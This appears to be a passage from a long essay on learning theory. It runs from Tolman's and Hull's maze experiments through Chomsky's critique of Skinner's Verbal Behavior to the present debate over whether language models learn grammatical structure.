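An exploratory drive would explain why the unfed rats formed habits, but it explains the sudden improvement poorly. Blind alleys are also new places, so exploration should reward entering them too, which could account for the many errors before the food appeared. We still need something like K to explain why the errors then fell. Exploration should also become less rewarding as the maze becomes familiar, so rats that already know a maze well should learn less from further unfed runs.

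The danger is that a theorist can invent a drive for any activity. David Premack found that children would learn a response in order to play pinball, and *The Nature of Reinforcement* remarks that a "pinball drive" does not bear much scrutiny. Premack avoided such drives by first observing what an animal or child did when free to choose, and ranking the activities by the time spent on each. He then predicted that the chance to do a preferred activity would reinforce a less preferred one. To apply this method to rats, a theorist would have to measure how much they like to explore before using exploration to explain what they learned.

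According to a related theory, animals seek an ideal level of stimulation and find anything that brings them closer to it rewarding. This can explain both a monkey's interest in a parking lot and a hungry rat's interest in food. But the theory is hard to test without knowing the animal's ideal level and its current one. One of its simpler predictions also appears to be wrong. If hunger already raises stimulation above the ideal, hungry animals should be less responsive to new things, which raise it further, but they are more responsive.

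### Ranked habits and a bias to the right

Neither K nor curiosity explains which new route a rat will take when its usual one is blocked. To explain this choice, Hull proposed a theory of habit hierarchies, in which a situation becomes tied to several responses of different strengths and the animal tries the next strongest when the first one fails. The theory made a risky prediction.

Tolman and Honzik used a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to the food. The short and medium paths joined before reaching it. When a barrier blocked the short path before the junction, rats usually backed up and took the medium path, as Hull's ranking implied. The experimenters then put the barrier beyond the junction, where it blocked both paths. Hull's ranking implied that the rats would still try the medium path next, but most took the long one, as they should if they had a map of the maze. The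 hierarchy was a productive extension of stimulus-response theory, but its prediction failed in this test. Other experimenters found that the rats' choice could depend on physical details of the maze, so the result did not always hold.

The sunburst maze prompted a more specific explanation. The rats had turned left once and right twice on the way to the food, so perhaps they had learned a general tendency to turn right, which would lead them to the side of the room where the food had been.

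Young, Greenberg, Paton and colleagues tested this idea in *A reinvestigation of cognitive maps* (1967). According to Kim, they sealed the maze, lit it from inside and carried the rats to it in opaque boxes, so that the rats could not use the room to find their way. After training on the usual turns, the rats tended to choose paths on the right, in the general direction of the food. Another group, trained on a route with an extra left turn at the end to make the numbers of left and right turns equal, showed no preference for the right.

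The turn-bias explanation fit the 1946 result and also implied that a different sequence of turns would change the rats' choices. But the extra turn changed both the balance of turns and the direction of the last one, so we cannot tell which mattered. Kim adds that Tolman could have said the sealed maze favored learning turns over learning places.

A bias to the right also does not explain why the rats chose path 6 over its neighbors. In Gentry's close copy of the maze, the rats had made the same turns, but none of them chose path 6. Nor can a general bias explain latent learning, because it cannot reduce errors in a maze whose correct turns include both lefts and rights.

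### Guthrie's rat, buried in thought

Edwin Guthrie, a stimulus-response theorist who thought that learning needed no reward, answered the complaint about length by arguing that Tolman's theory was incomplete. He wrote that Tolman had been so concerned with what went on in the rat's mind that he had neglected to predict what the rat would do. As far as the theory was concerned, the rat was "left buried in thought". In the grid example, this would be like supplying the 40 links without the search procedure.

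Guthrie and Tolman disagreed about how hungry rats had learned to pull in a pan of food by a string, eventually from 50 centimeters away. In *Tolman on Associative Learning*, Guthrie pointed out that untrained rats already grabbed at a moving string and pulled back on a pan that someone was taking from them. The experimenter had enticed the rats to pull while they were hungry and could see the string, and later they pulled without the enticement. Tolman said that the rats had learned to expect food, but he then needed a separate principle to say that a rat would act on this expectation. Guthrie also complained that Tolman's principles seemed to fit only "very nice and very wise people" and did not account for the many inappropriate responses that Guthrie had noticed in himself.

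Tolman conceded that animals learn many stupid things, but he replied that if there had to be a single principle, it would be easier to treat conditioning as a simple kind of expectation than to build expectation out of conditioning. His reply did not explain how an expectation leads to action. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram discussed this problem in *Images and Plans*, the first chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). They preferred cognitive theories but wrote that they knew of no adequate answer to Guthrie. They concluded that a cognitive theory would need more parts than its supporters usually gave it.

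In the sunburst paper, *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) admitted that in earlier versions of the theory, "this rat expects food at location L" had meant only that a hungry rat would run down the path it was trained on. A stimulus-response theorist could say the same thing in other words. Tolman's team tried to fix this by redefining expectation so that a hungry rat expects food at L if, when the trained path is blocked and several others are open, it takes the one that points directly to L.

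The new definition does connect the map to a choice that the trained habit would not produce. But, as Tolman and colleagues noted, a definition cannot be true or false. They asked instead whether any rats met it, and concluded from the 19 that took path 6 that some did. This test is very easy to pass, since the four or five rats that would have taken the path by chance would also have met the definition. The 34 that went elsewhere did not count against the definition either, because by its terms they had no expectation of food at that place.

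The team's suggestion that those 34 rats needed more practice was easier to test, and Gentry's extra trials did not support it. Herbert Birch and Sam Korn later gave their rats 20 more trials over ten days, and Kim reports that this did not produce more shortcuts either. The added training increased the lamp's influence on the rats. When the experimenters moved the lamp to the other side, every rat that made a final choice went to that side.

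## Chomsky's charge that Skinner's terms were either too narrow or empty

The complaint about length hardly applied to Skinner, who posited no hidden quantities like Hull's. In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) explained speech with much the same terms he had used for rats and pigeons. Chomsky (1959) replied in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* that these terms had a clear meaning in the laboratory but lost it when Skinner applied them to conversation.

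Chomsky did not object to studying behavior from the outside. Without evidence from the nervous system, he wrote, anyone who wants to explain what people say has only two kinds of data: the record of what has reached the speaker and what the speaker now says. Every investigator is therefore looking for a function f such that

response = f(present stimulus, past stimuli and reinforcement)

and he called this "nothing more than the definition of his problem". What surprised him was Skinner's claim that the function is simple. On Skinner's view, a few external factors already isolated in animal experiments are enough to predict speech, and the speaker contributes almost nothing.

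Chomsky expected that predicting the behavior of a complex "organism (or machine)" would require knowing its internal structure as well as its inputs. For example, a device that adds up the numbers it receives and one that keeps only the largest give different answers for the same list, so we can't predict either answer from the list alone. We can still work out which device we have by watching its answers, and Chomsky accepted that claims about internal structure usually have to rest on such observations. The point applies to a language model as much as to a person.

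### Two readings of the same words

In a typical Skinner experiment, a rat presses a bar and a food pellet drops into a tray. If pellets drop only while a light is flashing, the rat comes to press only then, and Skinner says the light controls the press.

Outside the Skinner box, we have to decide what counts as a stimulus. If any physical event the animal could sense counts, then nobody has shown that behavior follows laws. If only events the animal responds to in a regular way count, then behavior follows laws by definition, but most of what the animal does no longer counts as behavior. Chomsky thought a young science could safely admit that it hadn't yet shown that behavior follows laws. But he charged that Skinner didn't stick to either definition, and used the strict sense to make the theory look rigorous and a looser sense to make it look comprehensive.

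The argument of the review's second, third and fourth sections can be set out like this:

1. Skinner explains speech with the terms "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement", which get their precise meaning from animal experiments.
2. In that precise sense, the terms apply to almost no ordinary speech.
3. In a looser sense they apply to all of it, but then they only restate what we already say with words like "refers to", "believes" and "wants".
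4. The experiments support claims made in the precise sense only.
5. So the experiments do not explain ordinary speech on either reading.

Chomsky's argument also depends on there being no intermediate reading of Skinner's terms that is both broad enough to cover much of speech and strict enough to test. Skinner's defenders say such a reading exists.

Chomsky raised the same dilemma against Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* in a 1971 review, reprinted on chomsky.info. There he called the literal reading plainly false, whereas in 1959 he had mostly called it too narrow. One of his examples of the loose reading was Skinner's explanation that a pianist learns to play a scale smoothly because smoothly played scales are reinforcing.

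Skinner never wrote a reply to Chomsky's 1959 review. In a lecture excerpted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* page, he said that he had received it as a 55-page typescript, read half a dozen pages, decided that it missed the point of his book and stopped. In 1967, Chomsky wrote that he knew of no attempt to answer his criticisms. Kenneth MacCorquodale, a psychologist sympathetic to Skinner, published a reply in 1970. Skinner was glad of it and admitted that he had probably been "shirking a responsibility", as quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 26* (2023). The behavior analyst David Palmer published another defense in 2006.

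MacCorquodale and Palmer argue that an observer can identify a controlling stimulus without waiting for the response. They also argue that Chomsky attributed other people's theories to Skinner, and that *Verbal Behavior* interpreted speech using principles already tested in experiments.

### "Dutch", "Tilted" and "Hanging too low"

Skinner said that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the viewer might equally have said "Tilted", "Hanging too low", "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" We can say that the painting's angle controlled the response if the viewer says "Tilted", or that its height did if the viewer says "Hanging too low".

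Each of these explanations names a real property of the painting, but we learn which property to name only from the remark. As Chomsky put it, "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response." A painting has as many properties as we have ways to describe it, and all of them are present before the viewer speaks. Unless the theory predicts which property will take control, it is compatible with every remark on the list and many others. It therefore gives no reason to expect "Dutch" over "Tilted", and no remark would count against the explanation. In the rat experiment, by contrast, the experimenter decides when the light flashes, and if the rat presses just as often in the dark, the claim that the light controls pressing is wrong.

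A defender of Skinner can answer with an experiment. The viewer is shown 40 paintings, half Dutch and half Italian, with half of each group hung at an angle, and is asked where each one comes from. If the answer "Dutch" varies with a painting's style but not its angle, then style controls the answer, and we can predict what the viewer will say about a forty-first painting. If we ask instead whether the painting is hanging properly, the angle should control the answer.

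This is close to Skinner's own view, because he thought a remark usually has several causes. The introduction to the extended edition of Skinner's book gives the example of a customer ordering coffee, whose words may depend on the smell of coffee, the printed menu, the waitress's question and what another customer has just ordered. Such influences can add up, so an American who is unlikely to say "George Washington" after hearing "Virginia" or "cherry tree" alone will probably say it after a series of such hints. Skinner observed that the word "red" can prompt "green", "blue" or "color", whereas "red, white" makes an American likely to say "blue". In these cases we know the stimulus beforehand and can predict the response.

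Chomsky went too far in writing that we cannot control which property a person responds to, "except in highly artificial cases", since people do this every day by asking questions. But nobody had asked the viewer in his example anything. For an unprompted remark, the appeal to several causes makes the problem worse, because it gives the theorist more causes to choose from afterwards, and we would need to know the strength of each one beforehand to predict the remark.

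Even a successful prediction may depend little on the theory. Skinner listed ways to get a person to say "pencil", such as asking them to, offering a reward for a drawing of a cat when they have nothing to draw with, playing voices saying "pencil" in the background, or putting an unusually large pencil somewhere odd. Chomsky mocked the list. The methods would probably work, and the claim that they would is not empty, since they could fail. But any English speaker would expect them to work without having heard of stimulus control.

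Chomsky mentions better evidence in a footnote. In several dozen experiments, an experimenter said "right" or "good" after certain kinds of speech, such as plural nouns. In most of the experiments, people then produced more speech of that kind, usually without noticing what was happening. Chomsky accepts that this result was positive and partly unexpected. The experimenter's "good" is a reinforcement in much the same sense as the rat's pellet, so premise 2 would be false without the word "almost".

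### Talking about Moscow

Skinner held that a proper noun is a response under the control of a particular person or thing. Chomsky replied that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever encountering the man or the city. Elsewhere in the book, Skinner says that a stimulus controls a response if its presence makes the response more likely. But people are not generally more likely to say someone's full name when that person is in front of them.

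The second objection is weaker than it looks, because the effect of a stimulus can depend on other circumstances. The flashing light matters only to a rat that wants food. Similarly, if a stranger at a party asks "Who is that?", Eisenhower's presence makes "Eisenhower" a more likely answer.

Skinner also had a way to explain how people learn to talk about places they have never seen. He called a response to other words an "intraverbal". A person might learn to say "Moscow" after "the capital of Russia", so the stimulus would be the phrase rather than the city. This keeps "stimulus" in its literal sense but gives up the original definition, because the thing named no longer controls its name.

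Skinner's standard of evidence for intraverbals was also loose. He wrote that to explain a particular intraverbal we must identify an actual reinforcing event, but added that it is generally enough to show that the two words tend to occur together, as "sea" and "lake" do. When a person's responses do not match how often words occur together, he suggested that specific reinforcements might be responsible, especially if the speaker has an unusual history. That could well be true of a given speaker, but if nobody has a record of the speaker's history, the same suggestion can be used to explain away any exception.

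Elsewhere in the book, Skinner stretches "stimulus" much further. Chomsky cites his claims that an envoy reporting at home on events abroad is under "remote stimulus control", that the statement "This is war" is a response to a confusing international situation, and that the past-tense ending "-ed" is under the control of "action-in-the-past". But an event that is over cannot act on anyone's senses. For a similar case, "There was an elephant at the zoo", Skinner said that the speaker responds to current stimuli, including events inside the speaker. Those internal events are in the present, but nobody else can observe them, and citing them is no more informative than saying that the speaker remembers an elephant.

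### How to measure the strength of a word

Skinner wanted to explain the strength of a response, which he defined as the probability that it will occur under specified circumstances. He took energy, speed and repetition as signs of strength, along with speaking in unfavorable conditions, as when a scientist keeps talking shop on a noisy subway.

Chomsky imagined a guest who is shown a prized work of art. If speed, volume, pitch and repetition measure the strength of a response, the guest should impress the owner most by immediately shrieking "Beautiful" over and over in a high voice. A guest who looks in silence for a while and then murmurs the word would be giving a very weak response, though the owner might be just as pleased.

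This is funny but not quite fair. Skinner warned against relying too heavily on the signs, and Chomsky acknowledged that Skinner knew they could conflict. For example, we speak louder to people who are deaf, and a badly memorized answer may come late and still be loud. But it is hard to know what to do when the signs conflict. In the laboratory, the rate of bar pressing settles the question. For speech, Skinner said both that the evidence for each variable's contribution comes from frequencies alone and that overall frequency is misleading. Chomsky thought these claims were hard to reconcile.

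They are compatible if strength means probability in given circumstances. Suppose Ann lives where it rains on 10% of days and mentions the rain on 80% of those rainy days, while Ben lives where it rains on 50% of days and mentions it on 20% of those. If neither mentions rain on dry days, Ann mentions it on 8% of all days and Ben on 10%. Ben talks about rain more often, but Ann's response to rain is four times as strong. An observer who keeps track of the weather can measure this difference.

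The measurement requires circumstances that recur, and much of conversation happens only once. It also doesn't help where Skinner used "strength" for something other than probability. He described confirming a scientific statement as adding variables that increase its probability. Chomsky noted that, if we take this literally, we could confirm a theory by pointing machine guns at a crowd told to shout it. Skinner obviously had something else in mind, since his example was support for the theory of evolution from geology, paleontology and genetics. But to distinguish that support from the effect of the machine guns, we need the ordinary idea of evidence, which "strength" was supposed to replace.

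### The circular law of effect

In his 1938 book *The Behavior of Organisms*, Skinner defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to change the strength of a response. In his law of conditioning, also known as the law of effect, he stated that a response becomes stronger if a reinforcing stimulus follows it. Under his definition, this means that a response becomes stronger if it is followed by something that makes it stronger, which no experiment could contradict.

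Chomsky thought the definition was perfectly appropriate for Skinner's experiments on schedules of reinforcement. An experimenter who already knows that pellets reinforce lever pressing in hungry rats can still discover how the rats behave when a pellet follows every tenth press instead of every press.

Only some uses of "reinforcement" are circular. An experimenter can avoid the circularity by finding in one task that pellets strengthen bar pressing, and then predicting that they will also strengthen chain pulling. That prediction could be wrong, so the law has content. Premack's ranking of activities also avoids the circularity, because the ranking is made before the test.

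Skinner's second claim, that people learn and keep up their speech only through reinforcement, can't be tested unless we know what counts as reinforcement. Chomsky collected examples from Skinner's book to show that almost anything did. In these examples, a child is reinforced by sounding like an airplane, a speaker by a listener's silence, an artist by the effects of his works on other people, and a writer by the prospect of readers centuries later. Those readers come after the writer's death, so they cannot have strengthened anything the writer did. The hope of being read could have influenced the writer, and an ordinary explanation would have started there. Chomsky concluded that Skinner was using "X is reinforced by Y" in place of "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and similar phrases, which hid the differences between them.

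"Deprivation" has the same weakness. Skinner treated a request such as "Pass the salt" as a response controlled by a relevant deprivation. We could test this by serving people unsalted food and counting their requests. But for "Give me the book" or "Take me for a ride", Chomsky found no way to identify the deprivation except from the request.

Skinner often said that behavior reinforces itself automatically, which is easier to defend in some cases than in others. The introduction to Skinner's book compares a child learning to say words with a beginner picking out "Yankee Doodle" on a harp. The beginner knows the tune and can hear when a sequence of notes is getting closer to it, so no teacher has to reward each improvement. We can test this account, because it implies that children can learn to say a word they already recognize without anyone rewarding them, and that a child who cannot hear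 its own voice will find this much harder. Skinner also wrote that thinking is reinforcing because it automatically affects the thinker. Chomsky objected that, by this reasoning, cutting one's finger should be reinforcing too, since it also automatically affects the person who does it.

### Whose theory Chomsky was attacking

The complaint that Chomsky mixed Skinner's views with other people's is partly right. The fifth section of the review cites Blodgett's experiment and later work on latent learning, along with Butler's experiments on monkeys. The theory that reinforcement works by reducing a drive such as hunger has trouble explaining these results. But Skinner rejected that theory, as Chomsky noted in passing, so latent learning is evidence against Hull and other drive theorists but not directly against Skinner.

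Chomsky acknowledged this in a footnote. He explained that Skinner could reasonably ignore these experiments, because on his use of "reinforcement" no conceivable result could count against the claim that learning requires it. If a child watches an adult use a comb and then tries to comb its own hair, we can always say that the child finds combing reinforcing. In his 1967 preface, Chomsky added that he had meant the review as a critique of behaviorist speculation in general and had chosen Skinner as its most careful representative. That explains the mixture, but a reader of the fifth section could still conclude that experiments on rats had refuted Skinner.

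Chomsky also argued at length against the idea that children learn language only through "meticulous care" by adults who shape their speech. He attributed this idea to "Skinner and others", but his clearest source for it was a book by Neal Miller and John Dollard. Skinner did write that selective reinforcement gradually turns a child's babbling into speech. But in his account, as the introduction to his book points out, a child who has learned the separate sounds can repeat a new word at once, without shaping. The harp example also allows for learning without a teacher.

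None of this affects Chomsky's arguments about the painting, the proper nouns or the circular law, where he used Skinner's own definitions and gave page numbers.

### Interpretation

MacCorquodale and Palmer's most ambitious reply is that Chomsky asked for the wrong thing. They argue that Skinner used principles established with animals to show how speech could be explained, just as astronomers use physics tested on Earth to explain the light of a distant star, which nobody expects them to study in a laboratory. Behavior analysts disagree about the role of this kind of interpretation. *Interpretation*, a paper on Skinner's science, reports that one analyst treats it as a method for achieving prediction and control, while another treats it as an equally important aim.

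If interpretation is a separate aim, a failure to predict is no objection to it, but it also can't help us choose between theories by their predictions. If it is a method, it is fair to ask how well the comparison with astronomy holds. An astronomer can measure a star's brightness and spectrum, which limits the possible explanations. The corresponding measurements for a speaker would be a history of stimuli and reinforcements. According to the introduction to Skinner's book, his account of how listeners learn is "necessarily speculative" because such histories are usually out of reach. If the theorist has to supply these facts, the explanation is untested even when its principles have been tested.

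Chomsky gave an example of how an explanation that uses only well-tested principles can still be wrong. A nestling thrush at first opens its beak when something jars the nest. Later it gapes at a moving object of a certain size, shape and position, and aims at the part that corresponds to a parent's head. There appears to be good evidence that this response matures without learning. Yet it would be easy to explain it by saying that food gradually reinforced more accurate gaping, and one could probably train rats to do something similar.

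Reinforcement may still play a part in learning to speak, and Chomsky said that it undoubtedly plays a significant one. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* objects that textbooks often present the dispute as if Chomsky had simply won, though it grants that Skinner overstated his case. Some of the best support for Skinner's categories comes from teaching. According to *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming*, *Verbal Behavior* led to far less basic research than his work with animals, but it was fundamental to methods for helping young children with language difficulties, particularly those with developmental delays. In such lessons a teacher can choose the stimulus, decide what to reward and record whether the child's speech changes, so Skinner's terms mean roughly what they meant in the laboratory. However, a successful lesson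 does not show how other children learn to talk without one.

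## New sentences, "generalization" and what language models learn about grammar

The second half of Chomsky's case against Skinner concerns people's ability to understand new sentences. A teacher can reward a child for the sentences in a lesson, but most of the sentences people hear were never in a lesson. Chomsky pointed out that an adult reading a newspaper constantly comes across sentences that don't physically resemble earlier ones in any simple way, yet still understands them and notices small misprints.

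Behaviorists would call understanding a new sentence generalization. The word is clear for pigeons that peck colored discs, because an experimenter can measure how far apart two hues are and predict that a pigeon will peck less as the distance grows. Nobody had a comparable measure for sentences. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but report different events, while "A terrier sank its teeth into my uncle" shares almost no words with the first sentence and could describe the same event. Chomsky wrote that such talk of generalization "simply perpetuates the mystery under a new title." Unless someone specifies which sentences count as similar, saying that a reader generalizes only repeats that the reader understood.

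He made the same point about knowledge. Practice might well explain why someone answers "Paris" to "capital of France", which Skinner called an "intraverbal", a response to other words. But Skinner also put most of the facts of history and many of the facts of science in this category. A student who has practiced only "capital of France" can make a sensible guess when first asked for the chief target of the German blitzkrieg. People also paraphrase remarks in new ways and prove new theorems, as AI models now do. We can't predict a new proof from a record of practice the way we can predict "Paris".

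### The order of words

Skinner treated a sentence as a set of key words, mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives, that the speaker places in a frame of endings and small words such as "the" and "if". Chomsky replied that "Sheep provide wool" has no frame, yet English allows only one order for its three words. He also noted that "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "Marking papers can be a nuisance" have the same frame but different structures. Without "can be", we say that struggling artists *are* a nuisance but marking papers *is* a nuisance. To pick the right verb, a speaker must keep track of something beyond the frame and the order of the words.

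Chomsky took the general point from the psychologist Karl Lashley. Lashley argued that the order of words in a sentence, like the order of movements in other sequences, comes from "a generalized pattern imposed on the specific acts as they occur", rather than from a chain of responses in which each word sets off the next. Someone who begins a sentence with "either", for example, has already committed to an "or" that may be a dozen words away.

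Chomsky proposed that this pattern comes from a grammar, a set of rules that generates the sentences of a language much as axioms generate theorems. On this view, people recognize a new sentence because their internal grammar generates it, whether or not it resembles an old one. The argument contains three separate claims:

1. To explain how people handle new sentences, we must posit an internal structure that a record of stimuli and responses leaves out.
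2. Statistical similarity to familiar sentences cannot supply that structure.
3. Much of the structure is innate.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, and Chomsky was not equally confident of all three. In 1959 he was sure of the first. When he stated the second, he ruled out only "simple" notions of similarity. All normal children acquire complex grammars quickly, which suggested to him that people are "somehow specially designed to do this", but he presented his more detailed ideas as speculation. He saw no evidence for any specific account of how much experience and inborn structure each contribute. In 1967 he wrote that he would now be less hesitant about this alternative to behaviorism.

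### "Colorless green ideas"

Chomsky had published his best-known argument for the second claim in 1957. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither makes sense, but English speakers accept only the first as grammatical. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would therefore rule out both as "equally 'remote' from English" (quoted in Futrell and Mahowald, 2026, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*).

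The argument works against a program that estimates a sentence's probability from how often the whole sentence has occurred, because both sentences have a count of zero. A program that multiplies the probabilities of successive word pairs has the same problem if neither "green ideas" nor "ideas green" occurs in its text, since one zero makes the whole product zero. But a program can also use its counts to group words that occur in similar positions. Even if "green ideas" never occurs in the text, many words like "green" occur before words like "ideas", and far fewer occur in the reverse order.

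Most language models do assign a higher probability to the first sentence, according to Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, and researchers had reported such results by 2000. Hao thinks these results refute Chomsky's wording but don't address his broader point. A learner that only stores sentences can never produce or understand new ones, so a theory of language learning must explain induction, the step from observed cases to new ones. Every language model takes this step in some particular way. Calling the model "statistical" doesn't explain how, just as "generalization" didn't explain how a reader understands a newspaper.

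A sentence's probability is also a poor measure of whether it is grammatical. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. A fairer test keeps the words the same and changes only the grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A rule based on only the previous three words would use "to the cabinet" and leave out "keys", which determines the verb form.

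Futrell and Mahowald report that, on sentences of this kind, GPT-2 preferred the correct verb every time after a plural subject and 79% of the time after a singular one. People get about 85% right on this task.

### The String Statistics Strawman

The current dispute began in 2023, when the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that the models had disproved the second and third claims. Their developers had built in none of the grammatical principles that Chomsky's school considered necessary, yet the models had learned grammar by predicting text. When Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", it produced lines such as "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly", which keep the structure and change the words. It was less good at producing nonsense, since "Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully"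 describes something that could happen.

Piantadosi accepts the first claim, however, and his argument depends on it. He thinks language models predict text well because they infer its hidden structure. He cites studies in which the models' internal states resemble the tree diagrams linguists draw of sentences. If he is right, language models are further evidence that a system needs internal structure to handle new sentences.

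In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answered critics of their earlier article. They argued that many of the objections shared a mistake, which they called the "String Statistics Strawman". The argument is that language is a system that generates sentences from structured representations, and that linguists have known since 1957 that the statistics of strings cannot characterize such a system. Language models, like the old word-sequence models, are statistical models trained on strings of words, so on this argument they do not model language.

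Futrell and Mahowald reject the conclusion because a system trained on strings may learn to represent more than strings. Children learn to speak from sounds, but nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model represents grammatical structure.

In the most useful experiments, researchers train a network on text that fits two different rules, then test it on sentences where the rules predict different results. Futrell and Mahowald describe two such results from Ahuja and colleagues (2025). In one, the training text was English-like and every subject stood right next to its verb, so the text fit both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun. The two rules call for different verbs in "The key to the cabinets is on the table", a type of sentence that was not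 in the training text. The networks preferred "is" to "are", as people do.

The other result concerned turning statements into questions. To turn "The subjects who will act as controls will be paid" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Someone who moved the first "will" would say "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" In an earlier experiment, networks of an older type learned a rule based on word order instead of sentence structure. Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different training objective, and their networks learned the structural rule.

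Hao objects to testing language models with such questions because most models have no operation for moving a word. There is therefore little reason to expect the mistake, and avoiding it proves little. The objection is weaker here because the older networks learned the wrong rule from the same data.

These results are better evidence against the second claim than fluent conversation is, because the networks could not have copied the answer from their training text. They also suggest a way to make "generalization" more specific. If we know which of two rules a learner tends to adopt when its experience fits both, we can predict what it will do with a new sentence. Machine learning researchers call this tendency an inductive bias.

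### What the critics say

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the first article with commentaries, several of them hostile. Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics" because the models are probabilistic and analyze strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures of thought. But a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Linguists have long worked with grammars that attach a probability to each rule, so the fact that a model outputs probabilities does not show whether it has learned structure.

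Murphy and colleagues argue that language models can mimic many features of language because neural networks can approximate any function. A similar complaint applies to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, which could fit almost any path a planet might take and so explained none of them. This argument is a good reason not to be impressed by a close fit to the training text, but it does not explain why, in the agreement result, the networks preferred one of two rules that fitted that text equally well.

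Murphy and colleagues also say that models do not reliably identify which sentences are grammatical. Some of their evidence comes from asking models directly. In one test, the model has to suppose that "glart" means both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, and then say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure of the answer, though Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended one. Judging a sentence when asked may also draw on different abilities from producing one.

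Results from Icelandic are harder to dismiss. Ármannsson and colleagues tested native speakers and language models on a pattern of gender agreement. They had found no exceptions to the pattern in a large collection of Icelandic text. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best language model available in 2024 was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Later models may do better, but these failures count against the simple claim that a model learns whatever is regular in its training text, and against the view that success in English shows a general grasp of grammar.

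### What a learner starts with

The third claim, about innateness, is difficult to test with language models. If a network with no built-in grammar learns one from text, a learner does not need an innate grammar to acquire a language, but children may still have one.

The networks also start with biases. Hao notes that a network's design limits the patterns it can capture and makes some generalizations more likely than others. She concludes that every learner depends on both data and inborn tendencies, so a simple contrast between nature and nurture can't settle the matter. Futrell and Mahowald describe the networks' biases as soft preferences that serve many tasks besides language. Rawski and Heinz object that such preferences depend on fixed choices about the network and its training, which are restrictions too. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every possible learner has some such restriction.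 They agree that people may have innate biases, even ones specific to language, and reject only the view that these must be strict, narrowly grammatical limits.

The main argument that children have an additional advantage is that they learn from so little language. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a reply to Piantadosi, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argue that people learn to speak from several orders of magnitude less language than the models receive. A blog post from ABAI, an association of behavior analysts, shows that some behaviorists also doubt whether systems trained on such enormous data sets can tell us anything useful about how people learn language.

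Piantadosi concedes that the models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child hears. But he thinks most of this text teaches them about the world rather than about grammar, and he cites a study in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words learned most features of syntax and meaning. Ármannsson and colleagues assume a child hears seven to ten million words a year. At that rate, a child has heard 10 million words by about age one and a half, but 100 million only after ten years or more. If the models need the larger amount, children still have a considerable advantage.

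### Chomsky on language models

In his 1959 review of Skinner, Chomsky rejected the idea that association explains how people speak. In 2023 he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull applied a similar idea to ChatGPT in a *New York Times* essay, writing that such programs are "unlimited in what they can 'learn' (which is to say, memorize)". His view of these systems is therefore close to the "just statistics" view, although his review of Skinner is now a standard source for opponents of that view.

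Chomsky can hold both positions without contradiction because he thinks people have a grammar and language models do not. The difference he sees is like that between a student who has memorized the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 and one who knows how to multiply. They give the same answers within the table, but only the second can work out 13 × 17.

In 1959 Chomsky inferred that people have a grammar from the way they handle new sentences, but language models handle new sentences too. Either the models probably have something like a grammar, or this ability is not good evidence of one and the 1959 argument is incomplete even for people. To keep both positions, Chomsky needs evidence on which people and models differ, as the two students differ on 13 × 17.

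According to the essay, one such difference is that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility", whereas people have an innate grammar that limits the languages they can learn. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) quotes the essay.

### Impossible languages

Linguists call a language impossible if it follows rules of a kind no human language uses, such as a rule that depends on counting words instead of on how words form phrases. To test a language model, researchers rewrite ordinary text to follow such a rule, train one network on the original and another on the rewritten version, and compare how well each predicts the kind of text it was trained on.

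How well a learner can do depends heavily on how the text is rewritten. If a program shuffles the words at random, even a perfect learner will do worse, because five different words can be arranged in 120 orders and nothing in the text indicates which order the program will pick. Reversing each sentence adds no such uncertainty. In principle, a whole sentence is exactly as predictable backward as forward, so any difference in performance reflects a bias in the learner.

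The best-known study, by Kallini and colleagues (2024), compared how well language models learn English and several altered versions of it. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the study, report that every altered version was harder to learn than English. Bowers and Mitchell reply that some were only slightly harder. The hardest version shuffled the words randomly. Another difficult one used a different fixed word order for each sentence length, so the network had to learn many languages at once. Murphy and colleagues add that the study never compared a counting rule with a rule based on phrases, the contrast that matters for Chomsky's claim.

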